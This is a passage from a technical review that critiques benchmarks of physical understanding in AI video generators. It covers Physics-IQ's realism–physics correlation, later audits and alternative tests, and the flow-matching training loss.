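| Pika 1.0, image | 1280 × 720 | 80.5% | 13.0 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, image | 1024 × 576 | 81.3% | 14.8 |
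| VideoPoet, image | 128 × 224 | 85.4% | 20.3 |
| Lumiere, multiframe | 128 × 128 | 86.9% | 23.0 |

Lower percentages mean greater realism, and Sora's 55.6% is far below the others. Gemini answered correctly on 110 of Sora's 198 pairs. Guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time, so Gemini may have been unable to recognize Sora's clips at all. Each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so the differences in the middle of the table are too small to rank those models.

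Gemini's explanations were often wrong or had little to do with what the videos showed. The percentages still have some value, because a judge that picks the generated clip 87% of the time must be responding to some real difference between the videos. But the explanations don't reveal which difference it was, and it could have been a blurred picture as easily as a strange movement.

The benchmark's human study asked about physical plausibility, so people never took this test on these videos. The evidence for Sora's high realism therefore comes from a single AI model, which is now more than two years old.

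### A correlation from eight points

Motamed and colleagues report a correlation of r = −0.46 (p = 0.249) between realism and the Physics-IQ score, so the more realistic models in this sample tended to be *less* physically correct. The sign is easy to misread because a higher percentage in the table means that Gemini spotted a model's clips more easily, which indicates lower realism. The raw percentages therefore correlate with the physics scores at +0.46.

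The p-value means that if realism and physics were unrelated, a sample of eight would still show a correlation at least this strong, in one direction or the other, about a quarter of the time. With eight points, r has to exceed about 0.71 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold comes from the test statistic

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

which must be larger than 2.447 in size when n = 8.

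A confidence interval shows more clearly how little the data can exclude. The standard method first converts r to a scale on which its errors are roughly normal:

- Converted value: z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = −0.497
- Standard error: 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√5 = 0.447
- 95% interval for z: −0.497 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or −1.374 to 0.379
- Converted back to r: −0.88 to 0.36

The true correlation could therefore be strongly negative, zero or moderately positive. Even if it were 0.5, a study of eight models would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. Researchers would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of a significant result.

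The plot also contains only six different generators, not eight, because VideoPoet and Lumiere each appear twice. The calculation treats the two versions of each as unrelated.

The correlation between realism and physics is negative only because of Sora. Leaving Sora out changes it to +0.21, and raising Sora's physics score from 10 to 20 instead changes it to +0.06. A rank correlation, which reduces the influence of such an extreme case, gives −0.24.

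The study sometimes words its result too strongly, since failing to find a correlation is not evidence that there is none. In the preprint, the caption of the plot calls realism and physical understanding "uncorrelated". The published caption has the more careful "no significant correlation", but the abstract still describes physical understanding as "unrelated to visual realism".

### Low resolution, extra frames and cuts

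The comparison would be hard to interpret even with more models, because the eight entries did not compete on equal terms.

VideoPoet and Lumiere normally generate a small video, then enlarge it with a second model. Motamed and colleagues skipped the enlargement because the small version was enough to judge the physics, but this weakened the realism test. Although the main text gives 256 × 256 pixels as the smallest size, the supplement lists 128 × 128 for Lumiere, about a sixtieth of the pixels in a Runway frame. It also lists only 8 frames per second for VideoPoet, compared with 30 for Sora. If Gemini was given sharper real clips alongside these, it could have told them apart by sharpness alone. If the real clips were equally small, the low resolution could have hidden flaws that would be visible in other models' videos. In either case, the percentages aren't comparable across models.

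Both of these generators also had multiframe versions, which gave them an advantage on physics. Gemini identified the four VideoPoet and Lumiere entries 82% of the time on average, and their mean physics score was 23. For the other four entries, the averages were 73% and 15. Small pictures and extra frames therefore help produce a negative correlation that does not depend on any conflict between looking real and being physically correct.

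The cleanest comparisons are between two versions of the same generator, because they share a resolution. Extra frames raised both generators' physics scores, but made VideoPoet's clips harder to identify and Lumiere's easier. Gemini's success rate fell from 85.4% to 77.3% for VideoPoet and rose from 79.8% to 86.9% for Lumiere.

Sora's data point has the most influence on the correlation, and the model's cuts to another shot distort it. The cuts lowered Sora's physics score by an unknown amount, but they did not necessarily make its videos look generated, since films often cut between shots. The calculation with a score of 20 shows that a correction of ten points would be enough to remove the negative correlation.

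A bias in the opposite direction is also possible. If Gemini recognized some clips by their physical mistakes, its verdicts would partly depend on physical correctness, which would raise the correlation between realism and physics. Nobody can tell from these numbers what the correlation would be without these effects.

The sample is also narrow, since it contains only early models with low physics scores. Later models have probably improved on both measures, so a sample that mixed older and newer models might well show a positive correlation from general progress alone.

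### Three meanings of "dissociation"

The statement that realism and physical correctness are distinct can mean three things, each needing different evidence: that realism does not guarantee correctness, that the two are uncorrelated across models, or that each can occur without the other.

One clip that passes for film but shows the wrong outcome is enough to show that realism does not guarantee correctness. The best-known candidate is Runway Gen 3's video in which a burning match touches water and lights a candle that wasn't there before. Motamed and colleagues point out that the candle at least suits the scene, and they see this as a sign of some understanding. The model could equally have added it because it was trained on footage of matches lighting candles.

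The match video doesn't pass for real footage, however good its frames are, because an attentive viewer would know that nobody had filmed a candle popping into existence. Sora's results are better evidence. Gemini could barely tell Sora's videos from real ones, if at all, yet they had the lowest physics score. The cuts explain some of that score, but not why people in the human study found the real video more plausible every time. A clip like the one of the ball that stops short of the dominoes would be even more deceptive.

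The claim that realism and correctness are uncorrelated across models remains unproven. Whether realism guarantees correctness is a separate question. Suppose the eight models' correctness scores had tracked their realism perfectly, rising from 10 points for the least realistic model to 30 for the most realistic. The correlation would have been 1, but the most realistic model would still have been far from reproducing the filmed events.

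Showing that each property can occur without the other also requires videos that are physically correct but don't look real. An engineer's simulation can do this by predicting a collision accurately and drawing it with plain grey blocks, but the study has no such evidence for its video generators. Among the models, Lumiere with several frames comes closest, because Gemini found its clips the easiest to identify as generated and its physics score was the second highest. But that score was 23 out of 100, too low to call its videos correct. VideoPoet's successful clip of a brush smearing paint across glass is more promising, because it was small and had few frames per second, but that clip would need its own realism verdict to count.

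The data therefore support only the weakest of the three claims, that realism does not guarantee correctness.

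## What the physics score picks up besides physics

A low Physics-IQ score can have causes other than wrong physics, such as Sora's cuts to another shot. In June 2026, Rädsch and colleagues published an audit that looked for other causes across the whole benchmark, with advice from Priyank Jaini and Robert Geirhos, who co-wrote the original study. Rädsch and colleagues found problems in the prompts, the reference footage and the scoring formula, and corrected all three in Physics-IQ Verified. More than half of the 198 test items had a faulty prompt, stray movement in the footage, or both.

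### Faulty prompts

The team judged 69 prompts unclear or false. One prompt described a paintbrush turning on a rotating platform, although only the brush rotates. A generator that followed this prompt would lose points for doing so. Other prompts didn't make clear which actions had already happened by the switch frame, left out necessary information, or used vague words.

It is difficult to correct a prompt without giving away the answer. In the new prompt for the tennis ball and the rubber duck, for example, the ball "rolls straight out of the black pipe and hits the rubber duck". This rules out a ball that stops halfway, but it also means the generator no longer has to predict whether the ball reaches the duck, only the collision and its effect on the duck.

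Rädsch and colleagues also gave every prompt a common structure. The original prompts specified a "static shot with no camera movement", but many models handle negation poorly, so the new prompts describe a locked-off shot with a fixed frame. The new prompts also specify a realistic scientific demonstration that contains only the described setup and actions. That restriction is meant to stop generators from adding things the prompt doesn't mention. For example, when Wan 2.2, an open model from Alibaba, was given the original prompt for a duck sitting motionless on a table, it added a hand that interacted with the duck.

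### Stray movement in the footage

In 59 test items, something moves that is not part of the experiment. Several scenes show a grabber tool that releases an object and then moves away, and the tool can take up much of the white area in the motion mask. Nobody could predict the tool's movement from the prompt and the switch frame, because a person outside the picture controls it. Other stray movement is predictable but irrelevant, such as the continued rotation of a base after it has set the experiment in motion.

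The team marked these movements by hand and froze the affected part of the reference video from that moment on. If the experiment ended before the recording did, they froze the whole picture for the remaining time.

### A score for each video

The original formula divides a generator's average overlap by the average overlap of the second takes. This gives repeatable experiments more influence than chaotic ones. Suppose the benchmark consisted of two experiments, and the two real takes overlapped by 0.3 in the chaotic one and 0.9 in the repeatable one. Two generators each match the ceiling in one experiment and reach half of it in the other:

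| | Chaotic experiment | Repeatable experiment | Average divided by average | Average of the two ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second real take | 0.30 | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
| Generator A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 62.5% | 75% |
| Generator B | 0.15 | 0.90 | 87.5% | 75% |

Physics-IQ Verified uses the method in the last column. In the same notation as the original formula, but with values for a single video and the second take of the same experiment, the score of that video is

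Verified score = 100 × ¼ × [ min(1, S/S\*) + min(1, ST/ST\*) + min(1, W/W\*) + min(1, MSE\*/MSE) ]

The benchmark result is the average over all 198 videos. Researchers can now see which experiments a model fails, and an unusually high value on one measure can no longer offset a low value on another.

The new formula also gives far more weight to the MSE. A generator whose MSE is five times that of real video now loses 20 points instead of 0.8, because the MSE's quarter of the score falls to a fifth of its maximum. A change in brightness or colour can raise the MSE without changing the events, so the revised physics score depends more on appearance than the old one did.

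### Six models on both versions

Rädsch and colleagues tested six image-based generators. Each produced four complete sets of videos with the original prompts and four with the new ones. All columns except the last use the original formula.

| Model | Original benchmark | New prompts only | Cleaned footage only | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 33.5 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 | 30.6 | 34.8 |
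| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 32.1 | 28.9 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 23.7 | 20.6 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 27.8 | 19.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 25.3 | 12.4 | 26.5 |

After the revision, Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.46. Four of the 15 pairs among the six models changed order, but no model moved between the top three and the bottom three. Chance differences between runs are an unlikely explanation, since rankings from resampled runs correlated above 0.9 within each version of the benchmark.

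The new prompts account for three of the four reversals and the cleaned footage for the other. The new formula raised every model's score but left the order unchanged. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports both scores for its own models and also finds the same order with either formula. Expanding the prompts raised the revised benchmark score of one of those models, built on a 16-billion-parameter Nano model, from 36.0 to 43.6.

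Wan 2.2 was the only model that did worse with the new prompts, and it also lost the most when the team removed stray movement from the footage. They suspect that some of its original lead came from that movement. Part of the loss is mechanical and affects every model, because without the stray movement the two real takes agree about 17% better on spatiotemporal IoU, which raises the ceiling the models are measured against.

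Sora 2's score under the original scoring doubled from 12.7 to 25.3 with the new prompts, which substantially reduced its camera movement. The model's ability to simulate physics was presumably the same with both sets of prompts. The new prompts also describe the experiments better, so reduced camera movement may not explain the whole gain. But Sora 2's MSE was still at least twice that of any other model, which suggests that unwanted camera movement was still lowering its score.

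Sora 2's score changed even more between runs that used the same original prompts. In October 2025, soon after its release, it scored 42.8 in a single run, higher than any of the six models in the table. A run labelled December 2025 scored 13.5, close to the 12.7 of April 2026. The MSE rose about eightfold over the same period, which would fit more camera movement or cuts, but Rädsch and colleagues don't establish the cause. Reports of a commercial service's score should therefore include the date of the run.

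### Several possible futures

Even with a clear prompt and clean footage, a generator may show an event that is physically possible and fits its input but differs from what the camera recorded. Rädsch and colleagues concede that the benchmark can penalize such a video. Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to Physics-IQ in *PhyGround*, a benchmark that relies on human ratings. They avoid the problem by writing the expected ending into their prompts. For example, a prompt that begins "A ball rolls across a table" goes on to say that the ball reaches the edge and falls off. This gives raters a clear standard, but the generator then has to depict a stated outcome instead of predicting one.

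The second take answers part of the objection, since it rules out natural variation between repetitions as the explanation for a score of 30. A generator that produced each outcome as often as nature does would, on average, match the first take as closely as the second take does, so it would score about 100 on the original benchmark.

However, the second take only sets the scale, and the program never compares a generated video with it. In chaotic motion, a ball might bounce left in the first take and right in the second. A generated video of the ball bouncing right would then get little credit, even though the real ball did the same in the second take. The new formula can also give too much credit. If the two takes barely overlap, the ceiling for that experiment is so low that a generated video may reach it with almost any motion in roughly the right area.

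The second take also can't show uncertainty about hidden properties. *Physion++* (2023), a test based on simulated scenes, includes two domino arrangements that look identical. The middle domino is light in one and falls when hit, but heavy in the other and may stay standing. Repeating a filmed experiment with the same objects would not show this difference, because the hidden weight is the same both times. Similarly, a generator that sees only one frame has to guess how fast a ball is rolling, but the ball may roll at nearly the same speed in both takes, which makes the measured physical variance small.

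The ceiling also has a simpler defect. Li and Wang (2026), in *What One Sample Cannot See*, note that 14 of the 66 pairs of takes from the centre camera are identical files in the released dataset, so they agree perfectly. If the published ceilings include these copies, and the side cameras have the same share of them, genuine second takes would score only about 80 on the original benchmark. In the new formula, an identical pair has an MSE\* of zero, so every generated video would get nothing for that quarter of the score unless the code makes an exception.

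### When blur and stillness raise the score

Comparing one generated video with one recording can also favour a generator that always shows the same compromise between the possible outcomes. Suppose a ball hits a peg and lands one metre to the left or one metre to the right with equal probability. A generator that shows each outcome half the time will be exactly right in half of its comparisons and two metres off in the rest, so its average squared error is 2. A generator that always shows the ball landing directly below the peg, which never happens, scores better because its squared error is always 1.

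Li and Wang express this as a sum:

Expected distance to the recording = c + M + V

Here c is half the average distance between two real outcomes, V is half the average distance between two of the generator's videos, and M measures the mismatch between the generator's distribution of outcomes and the real one. In the example, c is 1 for both generators. M is 0 for both because, with squared error, it depends only on the average positions. V is 1 for the faithful generator and 0 for the other, so the faithful generator scores worse even though its variety is correct.

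The same calculation applies to the overlap measures, except that they favor stillness instead of blur. When neither video shows motion in a frame, the spatiotemporal measure counts it as perfect agreement. A frozen video therefore scores zero while the filmed object moves but scores well once the object comes to rest. If the real object moves in a given frame with probability p, a still frame scores 1 − p on average. A moving frame scores p × J on average, where J is its expected overlap when there is real motion. With J = 0.3, a still frame has the higher expected score unless the probability of motion is at least 77%.

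Li and Wang tested this with five open image-based models. They had each model remove the noise in two steps instead of the usual 35 or 50. The resulting videos were blurrier, and those from most of the models also varied less and stopped moving too early. Yet CogVideoX's score on the original benchmark rose from 30.1 to 35.6, and none of the other four showed a detectable loss. CogVideoX gained 19 points in the 19 scenes where the recording is still for at least half the time, and had no detectable gain in the other 47. Two-step generation also raised the scores of CogVideoX and Cosmos3-Nano on Physics-IQ Verified, so the revised benchmark does not solve the problem.

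Their alternative, Kernel Physics-IQ, uses two generated videos per scene, x₁ and x₂, and one recording, y. For each measure of distance d, it calculates

½ [d(x₁, y) + d(x₂, y)] − ½ d(x₁, x₂)

The subtraction removes the penalty for variety. Li and Wang also replace the squared pixel error with its square root, because the squared version would give the two generators in the example the same score. With the square root, where lower is better, the faithful generator gets 0.5 and the one that always chooses the middle gets 1. They then combine the measures and rescale the result so that the true distribution of outcomes would score 1.

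All five models did worse on this score with two steps than with the full number. But even with the full number, their results, from 0.698 to 0.766, are poor, since tiny random specks of motion would get about 0.695 on the overlap part of the score. The models therefore remain far from the real distribution of outcomes even without a penalty for variety.

Missing information explains some of the remaining gap. Li and Wang gave Cosmos3-Nano the preceding second of real video in 32 scenes, most of them chosen because something was already moving, and its score rose by 0.097. Repeating the first frame instead made no detectable difference. In 15 of these scenes, they also put the earlier frames in the wrong order, which lowered the score by 0.067 compared with the correct order. So the benefit seems to come partly from information about how things move.

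### Changed pixels and physical quantities

Motamed and colleagues acknowledge that none of the measures in either version directly quantifies a physical phenomenon. The program does not estimate speed, mass, energy or momentum. A video in which water gains volume as it pours would still score well if the stream and the rising surface changed nearly the right pixels. Stable Video Diffusion often invented objects and moved things implausibly, but its spatial IoU was close to Pika's and Sora's.

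A high score is still informative, because a video can hardly score well on all the measures unless the right things happen in the right places at about the right time. When a video scores low, someone has to watch it to find out why.

### What changes for the claim about realism

Rädsch and colleagues did not repeat the realism test, and they tested six models, none of them from the original study. The correlation between realism and physics has therefore not been recalculated with corrected scores, although they repeat in their conclusion the original finding that the two are "largely uncorrelated".

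Their results make the negative sign of that correlation even less trustworthy. The sign depended on the first Sora's physics score of 10, and ten more points would have removed it. Sora 2 gained 12.6 points from better prompts alone. Nobody has published the first Sora's score with the new prompts, but it had similar camera problems, so a similar gain is plausible. A new study would also have to treat the revised formula with care, because a quarter of the score now comes from comparing pictures directly, and better-looking videos could score higher without showing more accurate events.

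The weaker claim, that realism does not guarantee correctness, still holds after the audit. The corrections raised Sora 2's score by about 14 points and changed the other five models' scores by 2 to 7 points. Grok Imagine Video, the best of the six on the revised benchmark, is still 65 points below the ceiling.

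## Other tests that separate looking right from being right

Most of the physics scores so far come from the same 66 experiments and the same method of comparing changed pixels. If that method had produced the gap between realism and physics, the gap should not appear in tests that measure physics in other ways. Several groups published such tests in 2026, many of them using newer models. The gap appears in every test that reports scores. The results differ more on whether better-looking models also get the physics right more often.

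### Experts searching for errors

*Physion-Eval* starts from 2,486 real clips in which a physical process is clearly visible. Of these, 1,734 show mechanical, thermal or optical events from a third-person view, and 752 show kitchen work from a first-person view. Five generators produced their own versions of each clip from its first frame and a caption. Ninety annotators with degrees in science or engineering then looked for physical glitches. Two of them annotated each video independently, and a more senior annotator settled any disagreement.

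| Model | Third-person videos with a glitch | First-person videos with a glitch |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| All five | 83.3% | 93.5% |

These rates are high partly because one glitch anywhere in a video is enough for it to count. Third-person videos averaged 1.3 glitches and first-person videos 1.6, with an average severity slightly above 3 on a five-point scale. The experts annotated only generated videos, so the study doesn't measure how many glitches they would have reported in real ones. They looked for violations of physics rather than differences from the original clip, so a ball that stops too early could go unreported.

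A second experiment did include real clips, mixed in equal numbers with generated ones that all contained a clear glitch. Sixteen untrained viewers judged whether each clip looked physically realistic. They rejected faulty third-person clips only 25 to 37 percentage points more often than real ones, depending on the generator. Perfect judgment would have produced a difference of 100 points. For first-person clips, the difference was 48 to 62 points. Many videos with a clear physical error therefore still looked right to ordinary people, especially from the third-person view that most footage uses. The AI judges did worse, reaching at most 19 points for third-person clips and 10 for first-person clips.

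Wan 2.2, the only open model of the five, had nearly the highest number of faulty third-person videos but the lowest number of faulty first-person ones. *Physion-Eval* suggests that commercial developers favour cinematic looks, which makes first-person scenes less consistent. The study did not measure visual quality separately, so it cannot test this explanation.

### Checking conserved quantities

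Real footage can also serve as a starting point without serving as the answer. The benchmark *MORPHEUS* uses 130 filmed videos of simple physical systems as input for generators, then checks whether the generated motion obeys the conservation laws that apply to each system. Take a pendulum of length L. With θ as its angle from the vertical and ω as its angular speed, its energy per kilogram is

E/m = ½L²ω² + gL(1 − cos θ)

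A pendulum's kinetic energy is largest at the bottom of the swing and its potential energy at the top. Without friction, their sum stays constant. If a generated pendulum rises higher on every swing with nothing pushing it, the sum grows, which violates conservation of energy.

To apply such a test, a program has to recover the motion from the video. Rädsch and colleagues' benchmark does this with physics-informed neural networks, which are fitted to observed data and a governing equation at the same time. The paper's current version, *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025), scores only videos with a valid trajectory. Videos in which a pendulum dissolves halfway through would be left out of a generator's score, so the score means little without the share of videos that qualified.

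*Probing Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, presents conservation laws as an alternative to trajectory matching, which penalizes other plausible continuations. But conservation laws are also more permissive, since a pendulum that starts its swing from half the correct height conserves energy just as well as one that starts from the correct height. The benchmark therefore defines plausibility exactly but doesn't fully test correctness.

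### Ratios that need no reference video

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 40 tasks covering mechanics, optics, fluids, melting, electromagnetism and surface tension. Each task consists of an AI-generated first image and a prompt that describes how the experiment proceeds, and none uses filmed footage. Eight image-based generators each produced four videos per task, 1,280 in total.

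Nobody knows how many centimetres a pixel represents in a generated scene, so the tests use ratios in which such unknowns cancel. If someone throws a ball at speed v and angle θ, its maximum height is H = v² sin²θ / 2g and its range is R = v² sin 2θ / g. Dividing one by the other gives

H/R = ¼ tan θ

Without air resistance, a ball launched at 45 degrees over level ground rises to exactly ¼ of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever the speed, the strength of gravity or the size of a pixel. A ball released from rest covers distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 over three equal intervals of time.

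A program tracks the objects, calculates the error e, and for most measures converts it into a score of 1 / (1 + |e|/a), where a is a tolerance chosen for each test. For free fall, a is 0.10 and e is a relative error, so an error of 10% halves the score. The test of a 45-degree throw is more lenient, because the score halves only when H/R differs from ¼ by 0.10, which is 40% of the correct value. An AI judge also rates, from 0 to 100, how well the necessary objects and events stay visible and consistent. The physics score makes up 85% of the total and this rating 15%, but the physics score counts only if the rating is at least 80.

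ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had the highest total, 57.8 out of 100, ahead of MiniMax H3 at 54.9. CogVideoX1.5 had the lowest, 18.8. The scores depend on the size of the errors and on the chosen tolerances, so 57.8 does not mean that 58% of the physics was right.

The free-fall task shows most clearly that a video can look orderly and still be wrong. Every video passed the consistency check, meaning the judge rated the ball as persisting and moving continuously, but the average total was only 26.6. Consistency accounts for 12 to 15 of those points, so the average physics score was about 14 to 17 out of 100. A ball that fell at constant speed would get 12 on the test of the 1 : 3 : 5 ratio. Some of the low scores may come from the program, since a completed measurement that can't resolve the motion usually counts as zero. The test is also lenient in one way, because gravity cancels out of the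 ratio and a ball that fell as slowly as on the Moon could get full marks.

The generators did far better where the right answer is a state of rest. When liquid settles in connected vessels, its surfaces should end up level, and all eight models scored between 93 and 99 on this task. But none got any physics points on a task in which a floating piece of ice with a stone inside melts. The water level should fall, because the stone displaces its own weight in water while the ice holds it up, but only its own volume after it sinks. A model can produce level surfaces by copying how vessels usually look, but few videos show the process that makes the water level fall.

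Gao and colleagues tested their program on 480 simple animations calculated from the correct equations, and it gave them an average physics score of 97.5. On generated videos, it ranked pairs in the same order as a human annotator 51.6% of the time, with ties allowed. Human annotators agreed with each other on only 56.6% of the same pairs, so the program came close to a low human level of agreement.

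Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measure more varied scenes in *PVBench*, including many with robots. They wrote prompts for 600 scenes and had six video models generate each scene once from text alone and once from text and an image. Specialized vision models then estimated quantities such as depth, position, speed and momentum, although an AI judge still scored properties that are hard to measure, such as changes of phase. The video models did worst on mechanics and conservation laws, where even Seedance 2.5 scored only 30 out of 100.

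Chen and colleagues also had an AI judge score properties that their program could measure. The judge gave full marks 74% of the time, and its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.14, compared with 0.84 for the program's measurements. This is good evidence for measuring where possible. The paper also reports a lower score for physics (46) than for visual quality (68), but this is weaker evidence of a gap because the researchers set the thresholds for the physics scores by hand, so the two scores are not on a common scale.

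### Properties that the first frame does not show

*PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) separates plausibility from correctness by using physical properties that a picture doesn't show, such as whether the tea in a teapot is as thick as molasses. The test uses 80 starting frames from public recordings of robots, each with an ordinary prompt. For 30 of these scenes, a second prompt kept the same frame and task but stated an unexpected viscosity, surface condition, elasticity or mass. Each of four generators produced one video per prompt, and the second prompts gave 119 usable videos.

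Annotators rated on separate four-point scales how plausible each video was and how well it reflected the stated property. With ratings of 3 and 4 counted as a pass, the results are:

| | Follows the property | Ignores the property | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 13 | 34 | 47 |
| Implausible | 15 | 57 | 72 |

Of the plausible videos, 72% did not show the property. When the prompt described tea as thick as molasses, all four generators produced a plausible pour without that thickness. Wan 2.2's tea poured like water, which would have looked normal to a rater who didn't know the prompt, and the video got the highest plausibility rating.

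Much of this result came from one model, a small version of MAGI, which produced 21 of the 34 plausible videos that ignored the property. Its robots often hardly moved, and it completed the task in only 7% of its videos. Among the other three generators' videos, half of the 26 plausible ones followed the property, compared with just under a quarter of the implausible ones. Plausibility was therefore a useful sign of correctness for these generators, but far from a reliable one.

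The 15 implausible videos that followed the property don't show that a video can be correct without being plausible, because getting one property right doesn't make a video physically correct. In one of them, a very heavy tape dispenser stayed in place, as it should, but the robot's hand passed through it.

A generator that ignores the property may be unable to show how molasses pours, or it may be able to but give more weight to the picture of an ordinary teapot than to the text. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the prompts deliberately contradict what the frame suggests.

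*PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests ten text-to-video models on 1,050 prompts, including "anti-physics" prompts that ask for violations of physics. If a model responds to one of these with ordinary motion, the video looks plausible but fails the task. That would suggest that the model's other videos obey physics partly because it reproduces familiar patterns of motion.

### Human raters as an instrument

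Several of these tests depend on human ratings, and raters have biases. In *PhyGround*, Lin and colleagues treat rating as an experiment that needs controls. People get tired, judge a video against the previous one, guess what the researchers hope to find, or give every question the same score to finish sooner. They may also give a good-looking video high marks for physics without checking its motion.

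The team recruited 459 raters at universities to score 2,000 videos from eight models. Each rater watched about 13 videos in random order on a desktop computer, without knowing which model had made them. Raters learned the difference between looking plausible and being physically correct in a short training session. For every video, they answered three general questions and two to four about specific physical laws, on a scale from 1 to 5.

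Even with these precautions, Lin and colleagues removed 107 raters (23%), most often for giving constant or nearly constant scores. Others varied their scores between videos but gave the same score to every question about a given video, which made their answers about separate laws useless. The team also treated viewing time, playback records and disagreement with other raters as signs of carelessness, but usually only in combination, since an honest rater may be strict.

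The remaining 352 raters ranked the eight models consistently. When the researchers randomly split the raters into halves, the two halves' rankings had an average correlation of 0.93. No model scored above 3.3 out of 5 overall, so careful raters could see the physical errors that measuring programs had also detected in these videos.

Small groups of raters were much less dependable. With 20 randomly chosen raters, the models' scores on the general questions typically shifted by 0.20 points, about as much as the largest gap between neighbouring models in the overall ranking. Each person rated few videos, so part of this instability comes from having fewer ratings as well as fewer people. Small panels still call for caution. The human check of Physics-IQ, for example, relied on five doctoral students in computer science, according to Motamed and colleagues' supplement.

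### The correlation in newer models

The negative correlation between realism and physics in the original Physics-IQ study came from only eight data points and depended on one of them. *PVBench* scores the same videos on both visual quality and physics, so it allows a new comparison. Chen and colleagues don't report a correlation across models, but their published scores are enough to calculate one. The physics columns here are averages over the benchmark's four physical areas.

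| Model | Visual quality, from text | Physics, from text | Visual quality, from image | Physics, from image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 68.4 | 46.3 | 67.7 | 44.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 68.1 | 35.2 | 66.6 | 38.3 |
| Wan 2.1 | 63.4 | 36.8 | 59.2 | 36.7 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 58.2 | 36.3 | 48.4 | 31.2 |
| LingBot-Video | 58.0 | 36.3 | 58.1 | 42.9 |
| MiniMax H3 | 55.4 | 40.1 | 62.5 | 38.5 |

The correlation between visual quality and physics is r = 0.29 for videos generated from text and r = 0.73 for videos generated from an image. Both are positive, unlike the −0.46 in the original study, but neither is statistically significant, since with six models r has to exceed 0.81. Each also depends on one model. Without Seedance 2.5, the correlation for videos from text changes from 0.29 to −0.71, because among the remaining five models Wan 2.2 has the best visual quality and the worst physics, while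 MiniMax H3 has the reverse. Without SANA-Video 2.0, the correlation for videos from an image falls from 0.73 to 0.23.

Visual quality in *PVBench* combines measures such as attractiveness, sharpness, flicker and amount of motion, so it is also not quite the same as realism. Nobody tested whether viewers would take these videos for real footage.

The ratings in *PhyGround* are stronger evidence of a positive relationship. The benchmark does not score visual quality, but one of its general questions asks whether objects keep a consistent appearance, shape and existence. Across the eight models, the published averages for this question have a correlation of 0.97 with those for solid-body physics. The correlation is statistically significant, but it probably overstates how closely appearance and physics are related. The two scores partly measure the same thing, because an object that vanishes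 is both a visual and a physical error. The same people also answered both questions about each video in one sitting, so their overall impression of the video could have influenced both answers. A convincing test would need separate groups to judge realism and physics, and many more than eight models.

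## What a pixel-level training objective rewards in theory

None of these tests explains why a generator would learn how things look before it learns how they behave. One possible cause is the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. According to *VideoJAM* (Chefer, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a loss based on reconstructing pixels biases generators toward appearance at the expense of motion. The mathematics of the loss partly supports this argument, but also shows that a perfect learner would not have this bias.

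### The flow-matching loss

Chefer and colleagues use flow matching, in which the model estimates the direction from noise to clean data. For one training example, let x₁ be a real video, x₀ random noise of the same size, and t a random number between 0 and 1. The training program blends the two:

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean video. The model receives xₜ, t and the caption y. Its output, u, is an estimate of x₁ − x₀, the rate at which the blend changes as t grows. If the video consists of n values, numbered by i, the loss is

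L = average of (1/n) × Σᵢ [uᵢ − (x₁ − x₀)ᵢ]²

where the average covers many videos, captions, noise samples and values of t.

For a single value with x₁ = 0.8, x₀ = −0.4 and t = 0.25, the blend xₜ is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and the target is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. A model that outputs u = 1.0 has a squared error of 0.04. Its output implies a clean value of xₜ + (1 − t)·u = −0.1 + 0.75 = 0.65, which is off by 0.15. In general, the error in the clean video is (1 − t) times the error in u, so at any noise level the loss is the MSE of the estimated clean video divided by (1 − t)².

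"Pixel-level" is a loose name for this loss. Chefer and colleagues call their objective pixel-based, but their model, like most current generators, works on latents, so the n values are not pixels. In the Wan 2.1 latents that Wu and colleagues use, each position in a frame corresponds to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels and holds 16 numbers. The loss still weights all values equally and has no separate term for motion or physics, but how much a mistake adds to the loss depends on how the encoder represents the picture. In a frame of 100 by 100 pixels, a ball with an area of 100 pixels covers 1% of the pixels but touches 4 to 9 of the roughly 156 patches, or 3% to 6%. A small object may therefore affect the loss more in latents than in pixels.

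An encoder can also lose a small object before the generator receives it. *Representation Learning*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, shows an autoencoder trained with MSE for a robotics task. The autoencoder had limited capacity, and its reconstruction left out a ping-pong ball that the robot needed to find. The same robot could handle baseballs, which affect more pixels. If an encoder leaves out the ball, the generator's loss on the latents can't reflect mistakes about where the ball goes.

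### From large errors to neglected physics

The argument that the loss favours appearance has four steps:

- The loss weights errors by their squared size and by the area they cover.
- In ordinary video, appearance accounts for most of the error and physics for little of it.
- A model of limited capacity reduces the largest errors first.
- A generator can therefore look right long before its objects move right.

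The weighting by size and area follows from the formula. The conclusion also depends on how much of the error comes from incorrect physics and in what order a real network reduces its errors, which only experiments can establish.

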